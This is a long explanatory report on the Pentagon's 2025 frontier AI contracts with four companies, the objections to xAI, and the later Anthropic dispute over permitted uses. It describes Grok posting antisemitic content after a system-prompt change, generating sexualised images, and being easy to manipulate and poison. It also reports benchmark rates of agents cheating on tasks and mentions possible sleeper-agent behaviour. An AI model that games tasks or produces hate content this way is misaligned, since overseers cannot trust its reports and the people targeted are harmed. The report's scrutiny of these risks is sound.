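# The Pentagon's 2025 frontier AI contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

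## The awards of June and July 2025 and the reasons for choosing four companies

In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) signed agreements with four American developers of advanced AI models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, to build prototypes for military use. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, meaning the Pentagon could spend up to that amount but did not commit to spending it. The buyer was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which was formed in 2022 from several older offices and works to spread data analysis and AI through the armed forces.

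OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic makes the Claude models, which already ran on some classified military networks through the software company Palantir. Google develops the Gemini models and sells to the government through a subsidiary, Google Public Sector. xAI, Elon Musk's company, makes the chatbot Grok, which had praised Adolf Hitler days before the July announcement.

OpenAI's agreement came first and appears in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), one of the Pentagon's regular lists of new contracts. OpenAI was to develop prototype "frontier AI" capabilities for national security problems in both "warfighting and enterprise domains". "Frontier AI" is the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models, and "enterprise" here means roughly office and administrative work. The Pentagon expected the work to finish in July 2026 and committed $1,999,998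 at signing. On 14 July the CDAO (2025) announced awards to all four companies together.

That joint announcement probably explains why some accounts date all four deals to July. One is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on contract documents that the outlet obtained by suing the government. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* treats the June award as a separate, similar contract, as if OpenAI had won twice. The official lists suggest that OpenAI won only once. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) includes only three new agreements from the CDAO, with Anthropic, Google Public Sector and a San Francisco firm, AIQ Phase LLC. The Pentagon did not explain who AIQ Phase was, but the CDAO named xAI the same day and no other entry fits, so xAI almost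 certainly signed through AIQ Phase. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* correctly reports that three companies joined an effort that had begun with OpenAI a month earlier.

### How a prototype agreement works

All four deals are prototype other transaction agreements. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets standard terms and conditions for ordinary federal contracts, does not apply to these agreements. Instead, the two sides start with a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

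The flexibility is meant to attract companies that might otherwise avoid defence work. These companies had told GAO they disliked slow awards, worried about their intellectual property and did not want to build a special accounting system for one customer. In exchange, the Pentagon gets less information about a supplier's costs, and GAO warned of weaker accountability and transparency. Because the terms were negotiable, the Pentagon and the companies could also negotiate what the military could do with the models, which became the central dispute of 2026.

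Congress set conditions for such agreements in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. The heads of the military departments, the directors of two Pentagon technology agencies and any official whom the Secretary of Defense designates may sign them. The CDAO said it had made these awards under its own acquisition authority. The project must be a prototype, but the legal definition includes pilots and new military applications of commercial technology, which reasonably describes adapting a chatbot's underlying model.

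At least one of four further conditions must hold:

- a "nontraditional" defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part in the project;
- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

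The four awards appear to have met the first condition. HigherGov, a commercial service that republishes federal procurement data, lists significant nontraditional participation in its records for all four agreements: *HQ08832590012* for OpenAI, *HQ08832590013* for Google, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase. The nontraditional label has little to do with company size, as GAO applies it even to Microsoft.

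The expected cost of an agreement determines who must approve it. Between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that this kind of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must approve the agreement and tie it to critical national security objectives, and Congress must receive 30 days' notice. Each of the four agreements falls in the lower band at its full ceiling. A single $800 million agreement would have fallen in the upper band, but this is not evidence that the CDAO split the work to avoid the higher level of approval.

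A small prototype award can lead to a large purchase. If the Pentagon chose a company competitively and the company completes its prototype, the Pentagon may give it a production contract without a new competition. That contract can be a standard one or, like the prototype award, an other transaction agreement. HigherGov lists all four awards as competed, so this route appears to have been open to each company. One such production agreement, which the Army gave Microsoft for a modified augmented-reality headset, was worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years, though the Army later cut back both the programme and the value of the award.

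By mid-2025 the method was routine. In March the Secretary of Defense had made it the default for the software acquisition pathway, a Pentagon fast track for buying software. Annual commitments through these agreements had grown from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Yet GAO found that the Pentagon did not know how often prototypes led to production, because it did not systematically track the standard contracts that followed them.

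### Ceilings and money committed

The contracts had a headline value of $200 million per company, or $800 million in total. At signing, the Pentagon committed just under $8 million, about 1 per cent of that total.

| Company | Date of contract notice | Committed at signing | Total committed, per HigherGov | End date, per HigherGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 June 2025 | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (March 2026) | June 2027 |
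| Anthropic | 14 July 2025 | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (August 2025) | July 2027 |
| Google | 14 July 2025 | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (August 2025) | July 2027 |
| xAI (as AIQ Phase) | 14 July 2025 | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (August 2025) | July 2027 |

Only OpenAI's figure reaches into 2026. By then, the contract's end date had moved back a year and its recorded potential value had risen by one dollar. The journalist Jack Poulson pointed out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that a little-known $3.5 million contract to provide AI training to the military's cyberwarfare command had brought OpenAI more money than the "$200 million" one.

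The work grew over the same months. According to The Intercept, later versions of the contracts added deliverables whose descriptions the government blacked out, and an amended OpenAI document dated 27 February 2026 covers new work, including placing company engineers with military units. OpenAI's procurement record dates from a month after that amendment and still lists a total of $2.0 million. Perhaps the extra work involved no new financial commitment, or the Pentagon funded it under another agreement or recorded the money late. The public data do not show which. The August 2025 figures for Anthropic, Google and xAI are too early to show what the Pentagon eventually spent.

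The sources also differ on how long the agreements were to run. The Pentagon gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date in all four notices, but Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, and HigherGov's dates for the three July awards are also consistent with two years.

The Pentagon's official notices, which are the better evidence, described four separate, fixed-amount prototype agreements. Some of the trade press described a different kind of deal. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* called the awards indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, under which an agency sets a maximum and places orders as needs arise. Washington Technology wrote that the four companies would compete for task orders. But the Pentagon used the indefinite-quantity label only for other suppliers' contracts in the same lists. The two arrangements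 look similar from outside because both have a high maximum and a small first payment, which may explain the confusion. When DefenseScoop asked whether the CDAO had placed any orders yet, a defence official declined to answer directly.

The money is difficult to trace any further because other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site. In *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access*, Poulson quotes a November 2023 GAO warning that the public would lack complete information on these agreements until Congress changed the reporting rules. The main alternative was the Federal Procurement Data System, which anyone could search without an account. In late February 2026, its website began redirecting visitors to another federal site, SAM.gov. Poulson reported that visitors need a login there to see such awards.

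### The strategy as the Pentagon stated it in 2025

The CDAO's July announcement mainly emphasized speed. The office described a "commercial-first" approach of applying models that companies already sold to military problems. Doug Matty, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this would accelerate the use of advanced AI in warfighting as well as in intelligence, business and office information systems. The companies were to develop agentic workflows, in which an AI model uses tools to carry out several steps instead of answering one question. In logistics, for instance, a model might look up stock levels, compare them with a unit's needs and draft the order.

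*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) notes that the Pentagon did not specify which missions it had in mind. The Pentagon had earlier expressed interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection.

The CDAO wanted the "technology and talent" of the four companies, so it was also buying access to their staff. It expected the companies to learn about military needs in return. The contract documents show that all four agreed to give the Pentagon feedback on its AI strategy and to brief it on where the technology was heading. This helps to explain the form of the awards, since a software licence would have been enough if the Pentagon had wanted only the models.

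The Pentagon was also getting models by other routes. The CDAO was already supplying them for general use to the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, through an Army workspace that runs on a commercial platform, Ask Sage. Other staff could reach models inside software they used daily, such as Advana, the Pentagon's data analytics platform, and the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs and which the military has used for targeting. The CDAO also planned to buy through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to get better prices. The four awards were for developing new uses, so an officer who consulted a chatbot through Ask Sage was not necessarily using anything developed under them.

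Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, told DefenseScoop that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes, and that proper testing takes longer than the award schedule had allowed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, was happy for officials to experiment but wanted them to say plainly how they would test the models before relying on them in operations. The CDAO responded that it would assess risks during prototyping, after making the awards.

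The CDAO said that the partnerships with the four companies would broaden the Pentagon's experience with frontier AI, and the official who answered DefenseScoop added that it would tailor its technical approach to "mission need and industry capabilities". Both statements fit a plan to try several suppliers and see what each does well, and the possibility of production contracts gave each company a reason to compete. Neither the CDAO's announcement nor the official's statement gives avoiding dependence on a single supplier as a reason. Officials may have considered it, since it is a common motive for large buyers, but the argument came to prominence in 2026 and should not be assumed to explain the 2025 awards. The four prototype agreements also did not make the companies interchangeable. TechSpot reported that when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in 2026, Claude had been among the few models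 available in classified settings.

### What each company said it would supply

The companies described their parts differently. OpenAI (2025) stressed administration, saying it would help the Pentagon find and prototype ways to improve health care for service members and their families, simplify the handling of data on programmes and purchases, and support "proactive cyber defense". It did not mention warfighting, which the Pentagon had listed first in its notice, and it added that every use had to comply with its usage policies. The company's national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, suggested the work could go further, telling Breaking Defense (2025) that the CDAO was creating a framework for using OpenAI's expertise to develop and test other solutions.

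Anthropic was more direct about defence, promising working prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on Pentagon data and help in anticipating how adversaries might use AI. Agencies were already using Claude Gov, a set of models it had built for national security customers. The offer did not include model weights, the learned numbers that would let the Pentagon run and alter the models independently. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them.

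Google's offer included more hardware. The Pentagon could use Google's specialised AI chips, its Agentspace product for building AI agents and its data centres across the continental United States (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). Google also had government approval to run its cloud system, cut off from the internet, for secret and top secret data. This gave it a route onto classified networks that did not depend on another company's cloud.

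xAI (2025) used the award to launch a government business, which Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* reported under its original name, "Grok for Government". The company offered Grok 4, its newest model, together with its search and tool-use features, custom models for national security customers and engineers with security clearances to install them. Models for classified settings were to follow "soon". xAI also announced that any federal agency could now buy its products through the General Services Administration, so the company whose chatbot had just caused a public scandal was entering the whole federal market at once.

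## The objections to including xAI

On 8 July 2025, six days before the CDAO announced the awards, Grok posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network, X, and called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked which 20th-century figure was best suited to deal with the "problem" of Jewish people, the chatbot named Adolf Hitler. Critics later raised four objections to the award: xAI had joined late, its owner had a conflict of interest, its model was unsafe, and the Pentagon had not shown that it tested any of the four companies' models first.

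### What went wrong with Grok

The posts followed a weekend update to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report, xAI had told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on the day of the posts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. They predict the next word, which they first learn to do from unfiltered online text. Hall thought the new instructions had encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of that text.

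xAI published its own explanation a few days later. Its engineers had run ablations, which means taking out parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduced the lines they blamed. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. As a result, xAI said, Grok put fitting in with a conversation ahead of refusing an unsavoury request, and it reinforced any hate speech already in the thread.

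xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and blamed outdated code in an update, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The news agency JNS reported that the code had been active for 16 hours and that xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. xAI suspended Grok's posting, removed the code, added safeguards and promised to publish the new system prompt.

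If xAI's explanation was right, a military version with different instructions might not behave the same way, but a few lines of text had been enough to change the model's behaviour drastically. Khlaaf made this point in her interview with DefenseScoop, arguing that a company or an adversary could push a model towards a particular view and so gain too much control over military systems. The July incident was also xAI's second such failure in two months. In May, the company had blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt for Grok's repeated false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. It published the prompt then too, but that did not prevent the second failure.

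### A late addition

Critics often repeat a former Pentagon contracting official's remark that xAI's award "came out of nowhere" after the Pentagon had considered other companies for months. David Ingram and Ben Goggin reported the remark for NBC News on 22 July 2025, and a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) later cited their report. The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk's xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access* names one of NBC's sources as Glenn Parham, a former AI technical lead at the CDAO. Parham, who left in March 2025, said the Pentagon had not talked to X or xAI before then, although the programme dated back to the Biden administration.

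The Deep Dive attributes the "out of nowhere" remark to an unnamed former contracting official. NBC's headline mentions only one "former defense employee", so Parham and the official may be the same person. The Deep Dive also credits the official with saying that xAI lacked the reputation or track record that usually leads to lucrative government contracts, but Senator Warren's office attributes this to "analysts". Fewer people may therefore have raised the objection than the number of quotations suggests.

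Parham's account is good evidence that xAI joined late, but he left about four months before the award and could not have seen how the Pentagon made its final choice. The competition could also have been fair even if xAI entered late. The CDAO said it wanted the most advanced AI American industry could offer, and xAI was about to release a new model as the Pentagon was completing the July agreements. The CDAO has not explained when or why it began considering the company.

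### Musk's government post

Earlier in 2025, Musk was a special government employee, a temporary position, and led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. The headline of Mathews (2025), *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, contrasts that work with xAI's celebration of its own Pentagon award.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who sits on the Armed Services Committee, raised the conflict of interest in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 10 September 2025. According to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), Musk had had access to sensitive data on contracts, national security and personnel. The trade publication MeriTalk quoted Warren as writing that Musk and his companies "may be improperly benefitting" from that access. She asked whether officials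 had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and whether DOGE had reviewed it. She also saw no sign that the contract limited what Musk could do with the data xAI collected under it.

The concern predated the award. In May 2025 Reuters reported that DOGE staff were using Grok to analyse government data. The story, carried by InnovationAus as *Musk's DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*, warned that this could give Musk valuable non-public information about contracts at agencies he did business with. Reuters could not establish which data the staff had fed into Grok. Warren also wrote to the Pentagon that month, urging it to keep AI contracting competitive (Reuters, *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*, 2025).

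SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) pointed out that two weeks before the award, President Trump had been threatening Musk and musing about deporting him after a public falling-out. That makes political favouritism from the White House less likely. xAI could still have gained an advantage from what Musk or his staff had learned earlier, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

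The Pentagon did not answer the charge publicly. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department replies to members of Congress directly, and xAI did not respond to the outlet (*Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*).

Two later events renewed the concern. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and already a defence contractor, acquired xAI. In a letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026), six Democratic senators then asked whether SpaceX might gain access to what military staff typed into Grok. In March the Pentagon named Gavin Kliger, who had worked on Musk's overhaul of the government, as its chief data officer. According to RNZ's *Pentagon's new AI chief has shared white supremacist, misogynist content* (2026), the Pentagon said Kliger would work directly with the frontier AI companies. The appointment came too late to explain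 the 2025 award, but it gave a former Musk aide day-to-day responsibility for projects involving xAI and its competitors.

### Warnings about safety and reliability

In her September letter, Warren called the xAI contract "uniquely troubling" among the four. She argued that Grok gave wrong names and dates when asked about historical events and lacked customary safety filters. She also argued that it had learned partly from X users, some of whom responded to Musk's request for training material with conspiracy theories. DefenseScoop, citing The Verge, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced new safeguards because their models were approaching a high risk of helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, while xAI had not mentioned any.

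This evidence mostly concerned the public chatbot, as did the next scandal, in January 2026, when Grok flooded X with sexualised images of real people. Researchers estimated that it had produced more than three million sexual images, including more than 23,000 of children, and state attorneys general and US allies opened investigations. That month, Hegseth announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform for commercial AI models. The six senators asked whether, before that announcement, the Pentagon had reviewed Grok's record or compared it with other models.

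Warnings from inside the government were more directly relevant. On 27 February, days after news that xAI had agreed to put Grok on classified networks, the newspaper investigation The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) appeared. Warren quoted several of its findings in her next letter, dated 15 March:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of government communications, conducted a classified review and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models.
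- People who had reviewed Grok for government use said it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated data corrupts the material a model relies on.
- The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI circulated memos about Grok's safety, then stepped down partly because he felt that safety had become "an afterthought".

Officials at the General Services Administration also found Grok too compliant and easy to manipulate, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, was campaigning to keep Grok out of the federal government.

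The loss of the responsible-AI chief mattered for testing as well as policy. The National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of one holder of the post, *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, says his division led the Pentagon's red teaming of frontier AI, in which testers deliberately try to make the models fail.

These warnings are stronger evidence against Grok than the MechaHitler posts, because officials were comparing it with other models for government use. But the public accounts all come from one newspaper investigation, and the NSA's review remains classified, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problems were or whether xAI has fixed them. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had required fixes and whether it had put Grok through the normal testing for defence purchases.

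In a brief public response, the Pentagon's chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said the department looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil, according to The Mainstream's *Warren questions Pentagon over xAI Grok access to classified systems*. The entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy also quotes Parnell as saying that no single prompt defines a model's operational capability. That is a fair reply to critics who judge Grok by its worst posts, but it does not address data poisoning or the NSA's findings.

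The libertarian magazine Reason called both Anthropic and xAI "particularly concerning" in *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies*. It objected to Anthropic because Claude's published constitution, a set of written principles that Anthropic uses in training, draws on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encourages consideration of non-Western perspectives. The magazine thought a military model should put American values first.

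Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that xAI was the bigger problem because it had published so little about Grok's values. He also cited reports that the model seemed to defer to Musk's judgement on some questions. Anthropic had been more open, but it had not published the modified principles for its government models. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which works on technology policy, thought it "highly unlikely" that any model's internal configuration would endanger national security. He expected the Pentagon to compare the four companies' results and stop using inferior models.

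### Whether anyone tested the models first

The argument about testing applied to all four companies. In August 2025, the CDAO told DefenseScoop that it would assess risks during prototyping. It mentioned "risk management practices" but not testing, which Shanahan called a missed opportunity. In his view, officials can trust a model in operations only if they have the company's own test results and the government can run tests itself.

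Khlaaf wanted an independent assessment before any experiments began. She said this had long been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and she took the Pentagon's recent decision to halve its operational testing office as a sign that it now put speed first. She also said a trial could itself do damage. If a company fine-tunes a model on military data, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data from the model's outputs. A model may also contain a "sleeper agent", a harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Even in office work, she said, small errors could build up and eventually affect intelligence or military decisions.

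The CDAO had a reasonable case for testing during the prototypes, because one purpose of a prototype is to find out what a model can do. That case is strongest for trials that use no sensitive data and whose results nobody acts on. It is weaker for work such as fine-tuning models on Pentagon data, which Anthropic had offered to do.

Neither the CDAO nor the companies described any test that the Pentagon had run before the awards. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it did "rigorous safety testing" and pointed to public rankings in which Claude scored well on resisting manipulation, but gave no details of testing for the Pentagon. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond. Almost a year later, Warren (2026) was still asking Hegseth how the Pentagon compared the accuracy of different companies' models for a given use.

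### Grok's arrival on military networks

Grok's move onto classified networks took months. In March 2026 a senior Pentagon official said Grok had been onboarded for classified use but was not yet active. On 1 May the Pentagon listed SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, among eight companies whose technology it would deploy on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

By September, military users had tried Grok in the Maven Smart System. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said they found it "way faster" than ChatGPT and Anthropic's model, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. This is the most direct public evidence that Grok was useful to the military, but it is a second-hand report from an official who was defending the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic. Speed is also weak evidence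 of accuracy or security. Michael argued more broadly that the Pentagon needs several models because the best one changes so often.

Grok reached GenAI.mil later than planned. Hegseth said in January that it would go live there "later this month", according to Air University, the Air Force's education centre, but it arrived on 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, identifies Grok's supplier as Starshield AI. The platform is open to about three million military and civilian staff and contractors, and more than 1.7 million had signed up by then. The Pentagon recommends Grok for operational needs such as market research and supply chain management, and ChatGPT for work with documents, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Dept opens use of three major AI tools for employees* (2026).

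Both models had clearance for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon's impact levels are about whether a cloud service stores and processes data securely, so clearance addresses part of the senators' privacy concern but does not show that Grok's answers are reliable.

### How the companies' models compare now

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat, for example by exploiting a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. The Pentagon's 2025 awards were for agentic workflows, and an agent that cheats could report that it had checked a unit's supplies when it had not. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on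 the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Company | Public model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan tested public models, and the military versions may have different instructions and safeguards, so they could do better or worse. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs, far more often than the best models from the other three companies. This gives some support to those who considered xAI the weakest choice. But Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse, and Google's results range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. The Pentagon would therefore need to test the particular model it plans to use.

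## What the companies agreed to, and the dispute over permitted uses

The public knew little about the terms of the four agreements until September 2026, when The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents, large parts of which the government had blacked out. The readable text shows what work the companies agreed to do, but has much less on how the military may use their models, the subject of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

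### What the released contracts contain

All four companies agreed, in the same wording, to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" and to refine their models in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

The companies would give the Pentagon briefings and advice on AI strategy. In return, the Pentagon could give them test datasets for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would also join tabletop exercises, in which participants work through a simulated scenario.

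The companies also agreed to forecast the dangers their next models might bring, so that the Pentagon would not be caught off guard. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. In her view, AI companies' forecasts have included little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The forecasts could still be useful, because developers know their unreleased models best, but they cannot replace independent tests.

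Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, saw a contradiction between the contracts and the limits on autonomous weapons that OpenAI and Anthropic later announced. The readable text of the contracts does not establish a contradiction, because "autonomous systems" could mean weapons, supply drones or software that defends a network.

The agreements differ in a few places. Google was to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts. Their later agreements may well have one.

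### The companies' own rules when they signed

Two of the four companies had loosened their published rules on military work before the awards. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, according to *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, an Intercept article reposted by Reader Supported News. The new version dropped those words but kept a rule that customers must not "develop or use weapons". An OpenAI official said in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) that this rule also applied to the Pentagon, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement that covered warfighting. OpenAI's later *Usage policies* (2025) still barred work on conventional weapons.

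In February 2025, Google removed a 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance from its AI principles, Fortune (2025) reported. In the new version, Google promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Both versions covered Google's own conduct, so neither set rules for the Pentagon's use of Gemini.

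Anthropic's public policy includes a clause that lets the company tailor its restrictions for government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, quotes the clause in *Anthropic Usage Policy* and points out that the public has no way to learn which exceptions Anthropic has granted. Anthropic did disclose one, for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies.

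xAI's public rules did not mention the military. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) told users not to engage in spying, "critically harm" human life, destroy property or develop weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, it would have ruled out much of what armed forces do. Under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), business customers had to follow that policy, and xAI could suspend them at once for a serious breach. The same bans on espionage and on critically harming human life appear in SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which took effect after the Pentagon had announced that it would put the company's technology on classified networks. The Pentagon therefore almost certainly has separate terms, but nobody has published them.

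| Company | Public rules at signing | Terms for the Pentagon | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No developing or using weapons | Public policy applied, according to OpenAI | Unknown for the 2025 agreement |
| Anthropic | General usage policy, with exceptions for some agencies | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | By contract only |
| Google | Weapons and surveillance pledges removed | Unknown | Unknown |
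| xAI | No spying, critical harm to human life or weapons of mass destruction | Unknown | Unknown; xAI could suspend ordinary business customers |

The best evidence on Anthropic's terms comes from its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

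Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two bans, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word. It could not see the military's prompts or directly observe how the military used Claude. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the system could not block anything.

### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. GenAI.mil launched on 9 December with Google's Gemini (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). By then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael had begun a three-month email exchange of draft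 contract language.

Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on 9 January, in an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026). He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to start putting standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He treated delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as intended.

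The two instructions could have different effects. A contract clause limits what a supplier can forbid in the contract, but a model may still refuse a lawful request because of how its developer trained it. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the second instruction can reasonably be read to cover those built-in refusals too. She traces the conflict to this memo, but Lin's account shows that the Pentagon had made the same demand of Anthropic months earlier. The memo extended the demand to every supplier and probably left Michael less room to compromise.

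xAI accepted the standard in February, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems*, a news aggregator's summary. Anthropic held out. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

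Anthropic refused on 26 February. It said that the Pentagon's latest draft had made "virtually no progress" on the two bans, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to national security. The next day Hegseth announced the designation.

### The arguments over a supplier's veto

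Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The charge rests on the principle that elected leaders and the officers under them answer to the public for the use of force, while company executives do not. Some of the Pentagon's critics share this worry. Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies should not be making decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility.

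Michael also objected that getting an exception to one of the bans could take too long during an attack. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time for such an exception.

The evidence that Anthropic wanted control over operations is thin, though. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had sought restrictions beyond its usage policy. The company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

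A contractual ban on a lawful use takes a decision away from the Pentagon. How much this matters depends on whether the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, and Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers.

Anthropic argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave the example of data that the government can buy without a warrant, including detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and can do this for huge numbers of people. A contract that permits any lawful use would allow this as long as it remains legal.

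One could argue that Congress, not a software company, should close the gap. Tillipman agrees that these questions belong with Congress and the courts, but she does not think "any lawful use" answers them, because it leaves the government to decide what is lawful and act on its own interpretation.

Amodei's main argument against using current frontier models in fully autonomous weapons was that they were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

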